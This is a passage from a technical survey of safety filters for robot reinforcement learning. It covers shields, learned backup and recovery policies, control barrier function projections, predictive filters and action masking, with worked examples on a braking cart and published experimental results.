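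The proof assumes that a stopped robot is safe. Thumm and Althoff take this assumption from an industrial standard that requires the robot to stop before any contact with a person can occur. In one of their simulated experiments, about 10% of episodes still ended with the person walking into the stationary arm, which they count as a safe collision. Krasowski and colleagues call this kind of weakened requirement legal or passive safety, meaning that the robot is not held responsible for collisions that others make inevitable. The assumption is reasonable for a light arm bolted to a table, but it does not hold for a quadcopter, which falls if its rotors stop, or for a car that halts on a motorway. The proof also assumes that the sensors locate the person within a known error and that the arm follows its planned path exactly, though an existing extension can allow for tracking errors.

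Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation with motion-capture data of a person walking up to the table and working there. With random goals, the unshielded policy had a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes and the shielded one had none. Both policies reached the goal about 65% of the time, and most of the shielded policy's timeouts happened because the person blocked the way. In a harder test, the person always stood on the shortest path. The unshielded policy still collided in about a quarter of episodes late in training and never learned to reach the goal. The shielded policy learned to go around the person, probably because collisions no longer cut its episodes short.

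### Learned backups

A braking manoeuvre requires a model of the arm and a speed limit for the person. If the robot sees the world only through a camera, or if the danger is that it might knock over a stack of blocks, an engineer may be unable to write down either the constraint or a suitable backup. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, learn both from data. A neural network called a safety critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation:

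$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\bigr]$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if the current state violates a constraint and 0 otherwise. If the estimated risk of a proposed action exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$, a separate recovery policy takes over. It selects actions only to lower the estimated risk, without regard to the task.

The discount factor determines how early the robot reacts. In a task of lifting one block without toppling its neighbours, one version used $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=0.75$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$. A violation certain to happen in five steps then scores $0.75^5\approx 0.24$ and does not trigger recovery, but one four steps away scores 0.32 and does. A higher discount factor gives earlier warning, but if it is too high, the critic rates almost every state as risky.

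The critic has to learn from examples of violations, so Thananjeyan and colleagues collect some before training begins, for instance by steering the robot into obstacles under supervision. For the block task they used 20,000 recorded steps, of which 363 were violations, and 1,000 steps worked nearly as well. When the recovery policy acts instead of the task policy, they still record the task policy's proposed action in its training data, so that it learns the consequences of its proposals. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely completed the task.

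Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best of five earlier methods in simulation, and three times as many on a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. In the block task, the recovery policy was already active in at least 95% of the violations that still occurred, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy could not avert it, in some cases because the warning came too late. When a second arm moved back and forth through the workspace, that share fell to 55% or 27%, depending on the type of recovery policy. The critic gave no warning before the remaining violations or any of those on the surgical robot, so a better recovery policy would not have prevented them.

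### Evading instead of stopping

Stopping does little to protect a robot from an obstacle that keeps moving toward it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024) train a backup policy to dodge instead. They start a simulated arm at random positions and speeds among moving obstacles and reward it for keeping its distance. The trained backup can then protect policies for different tasks without further training.

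The check resembles Thumm and Althoff's but uses a simulation instead of reachable sets. Before the arm executes a proposed action, a physics simulator runs that action followed by $N$ steps of the backup policy. If the simulated arm hits anything, the real arm executes the backup action instead. Both policies choose joint accelerations from a range that keeps the motors within their limits, so switching between them cannot overload the arm.

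Kiemel and colleagues tested the backup with a task policy that chose actions at random. The table gives the average time until a collision in three settings: objects on fixed orbits around the arm, balls thrown from random directions, and a person reaching for random points without regard to the robot.

| Backup | Orbiting objects | Thrown balls | Reaching person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 s | 3.3 s | 3.4 s |
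| Braking to a stop | 13.9 s | 21.3 s | 31.9 s |
| Learned evasion, simulated 2 s ahead | over 2,000 s | 160 s | 72 s |

The learned backup was safer than braking and also intervened less often, in 4.5 to 7.5% of steps compared with 7.1 to 9.7%. All the collisions in the braking row involved moving obstacles that hit an arm which could have moved out of the way. (Thumm and Althoff would count many of these as safe.)

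Randomness explains the big gap between the orbiting objects and the other two settings. A simulation can predict an orbit exactly, but not where the next ball will come from or where the person will reach. Looking further ahead does not solve this. When Kiemel and colleagues extended the simulation from 2 to 3 s, the time between collisions with balls fell from 160 to 116 s. When the simulation was given the person's reaching targets in advance, the time between collisions with the person rose from 72 s to over 2,000 s. There is also no safe place to retreat to among the thrown balls, and the robot was hit about every 85 s even when it followed only the backup policy.

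Simulating 2 s ahead took 2.4 to 4.7 times as long as the motion, which is too slow for a real robot. Kiemel and colleagues therefore trained networks on earlier simulations to predict the risk, which cut the computing time to less than a fifth of real time. The designer then sets a risk threshold, and a stricter threshold lowers performance. In tests with thrown balls, a policy that had 15% of its actions replaced at the start of training ended up reaching 0.70 targets per second, with a collision every 69 s. A policy that started at 30% reached 0.52 targets per second, with a collision every 89 s. These filters make collisions rarer, whereas Thumm and Althoff's filter rules out a defined class of collisions under stated assumptions.

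### Recovery before the failure

Recovery policies of this kind prevent accidents rather than deal with their aftermath. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) point out that this is true of most "recovery" methods in safe reinforcement learning, and they distinguish these from methods that help a robot adapt after damage. A robot that has already broken a glass needs abilities that a policy trained to steer away from the edge of the table lacks, such as clearing up the pieces or calling a person.

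Li and colleagues' method is also preventive. It aims to reduce failures that require human help while a robot improves a pre-trained policy through practice. Its safety critic uses a learned world model to predict the next few steps and adds up the predicted violations. Its recovery policy learns from demonstrations of how to escape near-failures. They report 73.1% fewer failures on average across three tasks with a real robot arm, one of which involved an obstacle that a person moved at random. Collecting all the demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes per task.

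In simulation, replacing this critic with the one from Recovery RL increased the number of failed episodes by at least 14% on all four tasks, and by 92% on a task with a rolling ball. Explicit prediction seems to help most when objects keep moving after the robot has touched them. The full method still failed in 3,393 episodes during a million steps of practice on a task with a fragile object.

### Stuck at the boundary

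A filter that interferes as little as possible waits until the last safe moment, so it tends to brake hard. It can also trap the robot. Suppose the idealised cart's policy always proposes 0.8 m/s towards the obstacle and the backup is to stop. At a gap of 0.55 m, the filter rejects the proposal and the cart stands still. The state hasn't changed, so the policy repeats its proposal, the filter rejects it again, and the cart stays forever 5 cm short of the closest position it is allowed to reach.

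If the backup is instead to retreat at full speed, the cart backs off to 0.65 m, advances to 0.57 m, and then has to retreat to 0.67 m because another step forward would take it to 0.49 m. It keeps moving back and forth between roughly 0.5 and 0.7 m. Neither behaviour violates the constraint, but if the task is to get past the obstacle, the cart never finishes it.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) takes the task into account when choosing a backup action. Dyna-Q learns a table of how valuable each action is in each state, along with a model of the environment. The shield checks whether the policy would remain safe for several steps. If not, it copies the part of the table that covers nearby states and updates the copied values by using the model to simulate acting in those states with the shield active. The robot then usually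 takes the action with the highest updated value, but occasionally picks a random one to break out of loops. A final check ensures that the executed action is safe.

Jin and colleagues trained a policy on a small grid and then put a wall across its usual path. The policy ran into the wall without a shield and got stuck with a shield that simply stopped it. With the predictive shield, it went in circles at the shortest horizon, but a horizon one step longer was enough to find a way around, in about 6% more steps than the shortest route. Each step took about 1.15 s to compute, compared with 0.72 s for a policy retrained from scratch with the wall in place. In another test, a closed gate opened at the third time step. Stopping worked best there because the robot was already waiting at the gate when it opened, while the predictive shield took about 6% longer.

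The predictive shield never executes an action that fails the safety check, but it finds the best route only if nothing around the robot moves, the model is complete and the horizon is long enough. Jin and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that can move one cell per step. After three steps it could be in any of 25 cells, more than half of their largest grid, and a shield that must avoid all of them leaves the robot few routes.

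## Projecting unsafe actions onto the nearest safe one

A backup action takes no account of what the policy proposed. Projection keeps as much of the proposal as safety allows, by solving a small optimisation problem in every control cycle:

$$a^*=\arg\min_{a}\ \|a-a_{\text{prop}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

Projection leaves a safe proposal unchanged, because the proposal is already the nearest safe action. At a gap of 0.55 m, the idealised cart may approach the obstacle at up to 0.5 m/s, so projection turns a proposal of 0.8 m/s into 0.5 m/s. One step later the cart is exactly 0.5 m from the obstacle and stops there. A filter whose backup action is to stop the cart would hold it 5 cm short of that point forever. Projection would also turn proposals of 0.6 and 1.0 m/s into 0.5 m/s, which matters if the policy is still learning.

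The filter must solve this problem many times a second, so it needs a description of the safe action set that a computer can search quickly, which barrier functions provide.

### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A barrier function $h$ gives every state a number that is non-negative in the safe set and negative outside it. For the cart, $h=d-0.5$. The robot stays in the safe set as long as $h$ stops falling when it reaches zero, a condition that goes back to work by Nagumo in the 1940s. But a rule that applies only at the boundary lets the robot arrive there at full speed. Some later methods went to the other extreme and did not let $h$ fall at all, so the cart could never approach the obstacle. The modern version, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out, lets $h$ fall more slowly the closer it is to zero:

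$$\dot h\ \ge\ -\alpha h$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The general theory allows any increasing function of $h$ that passes through zero in place of $\alpha h$. The fastest permitted decay is exponential, so $h(t)\ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, and if $h$ starts positive, it never reaches zero.

When the cart moves towards a fixed obstacle at speed $v$, $h$ falls at the same rate, so the condition becomes

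$$v\ \le\ \alpha\,(d-0.5).$$

At 1.0 m from the obstacle, $h$ is 0.5 m. With $\alpha=1$ per second, the speed limit is 0.5 m/s, so the projection reduces a proposed 1.0 m/s to 0.5 m/s. If the policy keeps proposing 1.0 m/s, the distance to the obstacle falls to about 0.68 m after one second and 0.57 m after two. With $\alpha=2$ per second, the limit at 1.0 m from the obstacle is 1.0 m/s, so the cart would only start to slow down there.

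The same inequality also applies when the cart is outside the safe set. If something pushes the cart to 0.4 m, $h$ is −0.1 m and the cart must back away at 0.1 m/s or faster. Ames and colleagues prove that a valid barrier function draws the robot back to the safe set in this way, which helps when noise or a modelling error has pushed it out.

For a robot whose motion depends linearly on its action, $\dot s=f(s)+g(s)\,a$, the projection becomes

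$$\min_a\ \tfrac12\|a-a_{\text{prop}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h\cdot f(s)+\nabla h\cdot g(s)\,a\ \ge\ -\alpha h(s)$$

The first term of the constraint is the rate at which $h$ would change if the action were zero, and the second is the action's effect on that rate. Minimizing a squared distance under linear constraints is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) is an early statement of the approach.

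The filter changes only the part of the action that affects $h$. If the cart could also move sideways and the obstacle were a long wall, a proposal of 1.0 m/s forwards and 0.3 m/s sideways would become 0.5 m/s forwards and 0.3 m/s sideways. This can leave a robot stuck. If the goal is directly behind a pillar and the policy always heads straight for the goal, the filter removes more and more of the forward motion until the robot stands still in front of the pillar. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes how the filter can create new resting points that attract the robot.

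### Learning the effect of an action from data

The quadratic program needs a model of how actions change $h$. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learn just that part. Their safety signal $c$ is a measured quantity that must stay below a limit $C$. A small neural network $g$ looks at the state and predicts how sensitive the signal is to each component of the action:

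$$c(s_{t+1})\approx c(s_t)+g(s_t)^{\top}a_t$$

If at most one constraint is active at a time, the nearest safe action has a formula:

$$a^*=a_{\text{prop}}-\lambda\,g,\qquad \lambda=\max\left(0,\ \frac{g^{\top}a_{\text{prop}}+c-C}{g^{\top}g}\right)$$

For the idealised cart, the signal is $-d$ and the limit is −0.5. With a control step of 0.1 s, $g$ is 0.1. If the gap is 0.55 m and the proposed speed is 0.8 m/s, then $\lambda=(0.08-0.55+0.5)/0.01=3$, and the corrected speed is $0.8-3\times0.1=0.5$ m/s.

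Dalal and colleagues trained $g$ on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task and then added the layer to a standard learning algorithm. In two simulated tasks, the policy set the velocity of a ball in a confined space, and in two others it controlled the thrusters of a spaceship between walls. With the safety layer, the policy committed no violations in any of the ten training runs on each task. Penalizing the policy for approaching the walls did not prevent violations at any of the six distances tested. On the spaceship tasks, only the policy with the safety layer learned to reach the target, because collisions kept ending the other policies' episodes before they found it.

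The count of zero violations does not include the random episodes used to train $g$, which ended at a violation or a time limit. It also depends on a buffer, since the layer began correcting the ball at a distance of 0.1 from the edge of a space 1 unit wide, and the spaceship at 0.05. A one-step check with a fixed buffer works only while the robot can stop within the buffer. For the braking cart, a 5 cm buffer would be enough only up to about 0.45 m/s, even if the cart began braking instantly.

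Assuming one active constraint is reasonable when only one wall is close. Corners caused no trouble in these tests, and Dalal and colleagues suggest treating the distance to the nearest wall as a single signal. They also found that a more accurate model did not always make the layer safer. When they repeated one random action throughout each episode, the network predicted the signal better but the layer performed worse, apparently because the data covered less varied behaviour.

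### Planning into a terminal safe set

A predictive safety filter looks several steps ahead, so it can account for braking distance without a barrier function for the whole safe set. It needs only a terminal safe set, a region in which an existing controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. For the braking cart, this could be all positions short of the wall at zero speed. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, proceed as follows:

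1. Find a plan of $N$ actions that meets every constraint and ends in the terminal set. Among all such plans, choose the one whose first action is closest to the proposal.
2. Execute the first action and store the rest of the plan.
3. If no plan of $N$ steps exists in the next cycle, look for one of $N-1$ steps. The rest of the stored plan qualifies, so this search can't fail if the model is exact.
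4. If the searches for a full-length plan keep failing, shorten the plan by one step each time. Once the robot reaches the terminal set, use the terminal controller.

The safety argument is the same induction that Thumm and Althoff use for their braking arm, but the filter can choose any escape route, including steering. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that this shifts computation from finding a safe set in advance to solving a larger optimization problem at every step. If the robot's motion is nonlinear, that problem is also no longer a quadratic program.

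The length of the plan limits the speeds the filter can certify. Braking slows the cart by 0.2 m/s in each 0.1 s step, so a three-step plan can stop it only from 0.6 m/s or less. With that plan length, the filter couldn't certify a higher speed even if the wall were a kilometre away.

Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the constraints along the plan to allow for model error. They tested this on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging (0°) to upright (180°) without passing 185°. The permitted range of states and actions shrank by 2% after one predicted step and by about 38% after 20. The terminal set lay around the hanging position, so the filter accepted an action only if the pendulum could still swing back down safely. With the filter, a simple learning policy succeeded after eight episodes without a violation, while the same policy broke the limit without it. Their theorem guarantees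 safety with a chosen probability if the model error is small enough, but they set the amount of tightening for this test by running simulations.

*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) structures its safety filter as a quadratic program but learns the parameters by trial and error instead of taking them from a model. The filter needed much less computation per step than conventional predictive filters, and it has a sufficient condition for proving safety. Extending that condition to uncertain systems and testing the filter on real robots remain future work.

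### Safety critics as filters

When nobody can write down $h$, a network can learn it from failures. Recovery RL switches to another policy when its safety critic estimates a risk above a threshold. A projection filter needs more information from its critic, because it has to compute the direction and size of the change to the action.

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) explains that when a critic is trained only to separate safe states from unsafe ones, its output changes abruptly at the boundary, so the filter can't distinguish better actions from worse ones until the system is close to that boundary. In one of the paper's examples, a switching filter that stopped a robot from spilling the contents of a bag also stopped it from lifting the bag.

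Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, try to give a four-legged robot earlier warning. They label each recorded state by whether the robot failed within the next $H$ steps and train five networks to predict this. The training also discourages sudden changes in the output, and the filter relies on the more pessimistic of the five predictions. It then approximates the effect of the action on predicted safety by a straight line, which turns the barrier condition into $g^{\top}a\ge c$, and corrects the action to

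$$a^*=a_{\text{prop}}+\frac{\max(0,\ c-g^{\top}a_{\text{prop}})}{\|g\|^2+\sigma^2/\lambda}\,g$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much the five networks disagree and $\lambda$ is a constant. Without the $\sigma$ term, this is Dalal and colleagues' formula with the signs reversed. Because the formula is differentiable, the training algorithm can pass information through the filter back to the policy.

The $\sigma$ term makes the correction smaller when the networks disagree, which tends to happen in unfamiliar states. The effect is usually tiny, which limits the danger. With the paper's $\lambda$ of 1,000 and a disagreement of 0.1, the term is 0.00001. It matters mainly when the action barely affects predicted safety, where a strict correction would be enormous.

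Ju and colleagues trained on flat ground in simulation and then added pushes, random errors in the actions and uneven terrain. Their filter kept the robot upright more often than an unfiltered policy or one with a one-step neural barrier function. Its critic predicted failures about 30 steps (0.6 s) ahead on flat ground and 25 steps (0.5 s) ahead on uneven ground, compared with 12 and 17 steps for a predictor modelled on *SafeFall*, an earlier system for humanoid robots. A horizon of 25 steps worked better than one of 50, which made the filter overcautious. However, the paper's list of settings gives a horizon of 5.

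These improvements make safety more likely but do not guarantee it. Even in the last five steps of an episode, the critic classified 8% of unsafe episodes as safe on flat ground and 18% on uneven ground. Removing the physics model from the filter had mixed results. A version that used the simulator's standard model sometimes predicted dangers that did not occur on uneven terrain and corrected actions needlessly, but it handled frequent action errors better than the version without a physics model.

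Other learned filters have come close to eliminating violations in simulation. *FAITH* (2026) reports safety rates of 99.98% and 100% in two environments for policies trained with its finished filter. Cutting the maximum penalty in the filter's training to a quarter of its original value reduced safety, so someone still has to choose a penalty. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) finds far fewer violations during training with a neural filter, but states that such filters lack formal guarantees.

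### Adding a filter to a finished policy

Projection can also protect a trained policy from obstacles that were absent in training. In *Towards Online Safety Corrections for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, Spalter, Roberts and Hiatt (2024) trained a simulated seven-joint arm to carry an object across an empty table. After training, they added a block as an obstacle in one of three positions. A quadratic program turned each proposed movement into a short path that stayed at least 1.5 cm from every obstacle. The results table covers 100 episodes for each position.

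| Position of the block | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Task success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the way | 100% | 0% | 83% |
| Partly in the way | 86% | 0% | 100% |
| Off to the side | 32% | 0% | 100% |

The filter never let the arm come closer than 1.67 cm. The failures occurred when the block stood directly in the way and the arm couldn't find a path around it.

Researchers have begun to apply similar filters to vision-language-action models, leaving the model unchanged, whereas SafeVLA and ShieldVLA retrain it. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) proposes a filter guided by the model's own attention and describes two earlier ones. Hu and colleagues impose geometric collision constraints on the model's actions as the robot runs, and Brunke and colleagues use barrier functions for semantic constraints, which depend on what an object is as well as where it is.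 A constraint on the gripper alone does not protect the elbow, so *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) covers several parts of the arm, and *VLPSA* (2026) aims to protect the full body.

Such a filter depends on knowing where the obstacles are. If the vision system places a cup 3 cm farther away than it is, a filter set to keep a distance of 5 cm keeps only 2 cm. The quadratic program can't detect the mistake because its constraints are based on the same wrong position.

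### Who supplies a valid barrier function?

The safety theorem for barrier functions assumes that $h$ is valid, meaning that in every state of the claimed safe set, some action within the robot's physical limits satisfies the barrier condition. Kim (2026) argues in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* that many papers omit this check. They choose a function with an obvious geometric meaning, such as the distance to an obstacle, and cite the theorem. Kim calls such a function a candidate. Without the check, the argument is circular because it concludes that the robot is safe by assuming that a safe controller exists.

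The braking cart shows how a candidate fails. Let $h$ be its distance $d$ from the wall. The policy now chooses an acceleration $a$, which doesn't affect the rate of change of $h$ immediately, so the barrier condition can't restrict it. A common remedy is to apply the condition twice. With the same constant $p$ both times, this gives

$$a\ \le\ p^2 d-2pv.$$

If the cart approaches at 1 m/s and $p=4$, the filter starts to slow it 0.5 m from the wall and never requires more than about 1.5 m/s² of braking. If $p=10$, the filter lets the cart hold its speed until it is 0.2 m away. Its brakes can slow it by at most 2 m/s², so it needs 0.25 m to stop and will crash, even though the filter has enforced its inequality up to that point.

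Kim found the same pattern in simulations of a robot that moves among ten fixed obstacles and can accelerate at up to 5 m/s². The table gives the share of 100 trials that ended in a collision.

| Constant $p$ | Top speed 1 m/s | 3 m/s | 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 4 | 17% | 68% | 60% |
| 5 | 50% | 82% | 74% |

At every setting, the quadratic program had no solution in 8% of trials or fewer, so most collisions happened while the solver was still finding solutions. A simpler filter that checked only the predicted position two steps ahead did even worse, with collisions in 87 to 93% of trials.

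When Kim repeated the tests with robots that can stop instantly, including a simulated arm with directly controlled joint speeds, every method avoided collisions, even a plain geometric constraint. Kim calls such robots passively safe because, among fixed obstacles, they stay safe by doing nothing. Successful tests on them are weak evidence that a method will work on machines with momentum. The idealised cart is also passively safe, as is Spalter and colleagues' model of the arm, in which the filter commands positions and ignores inertia. Their result supports using such filters on slow arms among fixed objects, but not on a fast vehicle.

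One reply to this critique is that the simple model is often adequate for robot arms, since many have fast low-level controllers that track the commanded joint speeds closely. Kim acknowledges this and objects only to extending the conclusion to other robots.

Another approach is to construct a valid $h$. Ames and colleagues start from an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, and define $h(s)$ as the smallest clearance the robot would have if it began the manoeuvre now. For the cart with full braking, this gives $h=d-v^2/(2b)$, which is zero on the boundary of the safe set without reaction time. Under mild mathematical conditions, this $h$ is valid because the manoeuvre always satisfies the barrier condition. The robot can do something else as long as the manoeuvre remains available. For complicated robots, though, the filter has to simulate the manoeuvre and calculate how its outcome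 depends on every state variable, which takes a lot of computation.

If the robot's motion follows polynomial equations, optimisation software can search for a provably valid $h$ instead. Researchers have done this for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) addresses how to verify safe sets that combine several barrier functions. Predictive filters avoid most of the problem, since they need a valid safe set only at the end of the plan.

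Kim advises stating the range of speeds and positions for which the claim holds, and checking that a permitted action always exists throughout that range. Lowering $\alpha$ or $p$ makes this easier, but it also makes the robot slow down far from obstacles.

### When no action satisfies every constraint

If the quadratic program has no solution, the robot gets no action. Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt (2026), in *On the Degree of Safety*, distinguish two causes. The robot may be unable to stay in the claimed safe set whatever it does, like a cart that reaches the wall at speed. Or the set may be fine but the function $h$ chosen to represent it unsuitable, in which case a different $h$ solves the problem. They also show that valid barrier functions for the same safe set can have very different values inside it, so a large $h$ doesn't necessarily mean the robot is far from danger.

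Constraints can also conflict. If the cart must stay at least 0.5 m from obstacles on both sides but is midway between two that are 0.8 m apart, it would have to move left to satisfy one constraint and right to satisfy the other.

The usual remedy is a slack variable $\xi\ge0$, which lets the robot break the constraint by an amount $\xi$ in return for a penalty. The form of the penalty determines whether the robot breaks constraints it could have obeyed. Suppose the cart at 1.0 m has a speed limit of 0.5 m/s, the proposed speed is 1.0 m/s, and slack relaxes the limit to $v\le0.5+\xi$. If the filter minimises $(v-1)^2+9\xi^2$, the best choice is 0.55 m/s, which breaks the limit. If it minimises $(v-1)^2+2\xi$, the best choice is exactly 0.5 m/s. Schoellig and colleagues give the general rule that, for convex problems, a large enough linear penalty makes the robot use slack only when the original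 problem has no solution. Ju and colleagues' filter has only a quadratic penalty, so whenever its networks disagree, its corrections fall slightly short of what the constraint requires.

Slack that the robot does use weakens the guarantee by an amount that the designer can calculate. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, write the barrier condition for discrete steps with slack $\epsilon$ as

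$$h(s_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,h(s_t)-\epsilon$$

and prove that if $\epsilon$ never exceeds some maximum, the robot stays where $h\ge-\epsilon/\eta$ with that maximum in place of $\epsilon$. For the cart with $\alpha=1$ and a step of 0.1 s, $\eta$ is 0.1. A slack of up to 1 cm per step can therefore add up to 10 cm, and the guaranteed clearance drops from 0.5 to 0.4 m. Nothing guarantees that such a maximum exists, however. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a valid $h$ to begin with.

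*Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second optimisation problem to predictive filters, one that always has a solution. If a small model error has left the robot without a valid plan, this solution steers it back to states from which the original filter works again, though the robot may violate constraints on the way.

### Model error and control steps

An error in the model shifts the boundary that the filter enforces. Suppose the idealised cart drifts towards the obstacle 0.05 m/s faster than commanded. With $\alpha=1$, it could settle 5 cm too close, where the filter commands it to back away at 0.05 m/s and so cancels the drift. With $\alpha=5$, the error would be 1 cm. A larger $\alpha$ reduces the effect of errors in this example, but on a robot with momentum it also requires harder braking. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety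 Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) shows more generally that, under disturbances, the robot stays within an enlarged version of the safe set.

Cheng and colleagues instead estimate the error while the robot learns. A statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts a range for the difference between the real and the assumed motion, and the filter corrects actions as if the difference were at the unfavourable end of that range. They tested this on a simulated pendulum whose assumed mass and length were both 40% too high. The pendulum stayed within its limit of 1 radian from vertical throughout training, but swung far beyond it when the same learning algorithms ran without the filter. In a second simulation, a car in a line of five always kept its required distance of 2 m, whereas almost all trials without the filter had collisions.

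If an error bound holds with 95% probability at each step, independently of the other steps, it will hold throughout a 100-step run less than 1% of the time. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore require their bound to hold with the stated probability over all steps jointly.

The barrier condition can also fail because it assumes continuous correction, while a real robot holds each action until the next control step. The cart moves $v\,\Delta t$ in that time, so at its highest permitted speed $h$ shrinks by the fraction $\alpha\,\Delta t$. With $\Delta t=0.1$ s and $\alpha=10$, the cart may use up its whole margin in one step, so the rule is the same as the one-step safe action set. With $\alpha=12$, it may move at 0.6 m/s when it is 0.55 m from the obstacle, and it ends up at 0.49 m. In Kim's crowd simulation, a robot that could change its velocity instantly had to cross a space with 20 moving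 obstacles, using control steps of 0.1 s. A barrier filter reduced the collision rate from 19.4% to 10.8%. Kim attributes the remaining collisions to conflicting constraints, limited speed, discrete steps and mismatches between the model and the simulation.

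## Letting the policy choose only among safe actions

A preventive constraint removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses, so no proposal needs correcting. A projection filter, by contrast, would change proposals of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 m/s all to 0.5 m/s at a gap of 0.55 m. How a designer removes the unsafe actions depends on whether the robot picks from a list of actions or from a continuous range.

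### Removing actions from a list

Suppose the idealised cart can choose only among five speeds: -1, -0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 m/s. The policy gives each speed a probability and draws one at random. A mask sets the probability of every unsafe speed to zero and scales up the others until they add up to one again. Krasowski and colleagues write this as

$$\pi_{\text{safe}}(a\mid s)=\frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\pi(a'\mid s)}$$

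where $\varphi(s,a)$ is 1 if a verification procedure has accepted the action and 0 otherwise. At 0.55 m, only 1 m/s is unsafe. If the policy gave it a probability of 0.4 and gave 0.5 m/s a probability of 0.2, the four safe speeds had 0.6 between them, and the mask raises the probability of 0.5 m/s to a third. The policy's relative preferences among the safe speeds stay the same.

Alshiekh and colleagues solve a game to build a shield for their hot-water tank, and the same game can supply such a mask. The mask then allows every valve setting that leads into the winning region.

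Some learning algorithms estimate the future reward $Q(s,a)$ of each action instead of learning probabilities. After each step, Q-learning adjusts its estimate in proportion to the error

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'\in A_{\text{safe}}(s')}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over all actions in the next state $s'$, so the mask has to apply there as well. Suppose the estimates at 0.55 m are 8 for driving at 1 m/s and 5 for the best safe speed. Without the mask in the maximum, the algorithm would value that position at 8. Because the mask prevents the cart from driving at 1 m/s there, no experience would correct the mistake.

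Masking is close to standard practice for discrete actions, according to *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski et al., 2024). It suits decisions such as whether a car should change lanes. It is less suited to robot arms, because an arm with seven joints and five speeds per joint has 78,125 combined actions to check in every cycle.

### Rescaling a continuous range

With continuous actions, there is no list to shorten. Krasowski and colleagues instead map the whole range $A$ linearly onto the safe range:

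$$\tilde a=\bigl(a-\min A\bigr)\,\frac{\max A_{\text{safe}}-\min A_{\text{safe}}}{\max A-\min A}+\min A_{\text{safe}}$$

At 0.55 m, this maps the cart's range of -1 to 1 m/s onto -1 to 0.5 m/s, so $\tilde a=0.75a-0.25$. An output of 1.0 becomes 0.5 m/s and 0.8 becomes 0.35 m/s. Different outputs stay different, whereas projection would map both of these to 0.5 m/s. But the map also changes outputs that were already safe. An output of 0.5 becomes 0.125 m/s, and 0 becomes -0.25 m/s, so the cart rolls backwards when the policy's output is to stand still.

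In effect, the policy's output now sets where the cart's speed falls within the range of safe speeds. If the policy keeps outputting 0.8, the cart settles about 1.1 cm short of the closest permitted position. If it keeps outputting 0, the cart backs away until the gap is nearly 0.6 m, where the mask stops having an effect. To hold the cart still at a gap of 0.55 m, the policy has to output 1/3. A policy that trains with the mask can learn which output to use because it observes the gap.

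Krasowski and colleagues avoid the shift by requiring both ranges to have the same centre. At 0.55 m, this limits the cart to speeds between -0.5 and 0.5 m/s, so the policy's 0 still maps to 0 m/s, but the cart can't retreat quickly. At exactly 0.5 m, where no approach speed is safe, the range shrinks to zero and the cart could never leave.

### Safe sets that are not boxes

The linear map also assumes that each action component has independent limits. This fails for a drone with two rotors, whose vertical motion depends on the sum of the thrusts and rotation on the difference. When Stolz and colleagues tried to describe the safe actions of such a drone by separate intervals, they often found no solution. They developed three masks for convex sets (sets without dents or holes).

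The ray mask draws a line from the centre $c$ of the safe set through the policy's output and shrinks the distance along it:

$$\tilde a=c+\frac{\lambda_{\text{safe}}(a)}{\lambda_{A}(a)}\,(a-c)$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ and $\lambda_A$ are the distances from $c$ to the edge of the safe set and to the edge of the whole action space in that direction. At 0.55 m, the cart's safe range is centred at -0.25 m/s. An output of 0.8 becomes 0.38 m/s and an output of 0 becomes -0.1 m/s, but outputs below -0.25 m/s don't change because the safe set reaches the edge of the action space on that side.

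The generator mask requires the safe set to be a zonotope, a shape such as a hexagon that is formed by adding line segments. The policy outputs a vector $a$ with one number between -1 and 1 for each segment, and the action is $\tilde a=c+Ga$, where the columns of $G$ are the segments. For the cart, $c=-0.25$ and $G=0.75$, which gives the linear map again.

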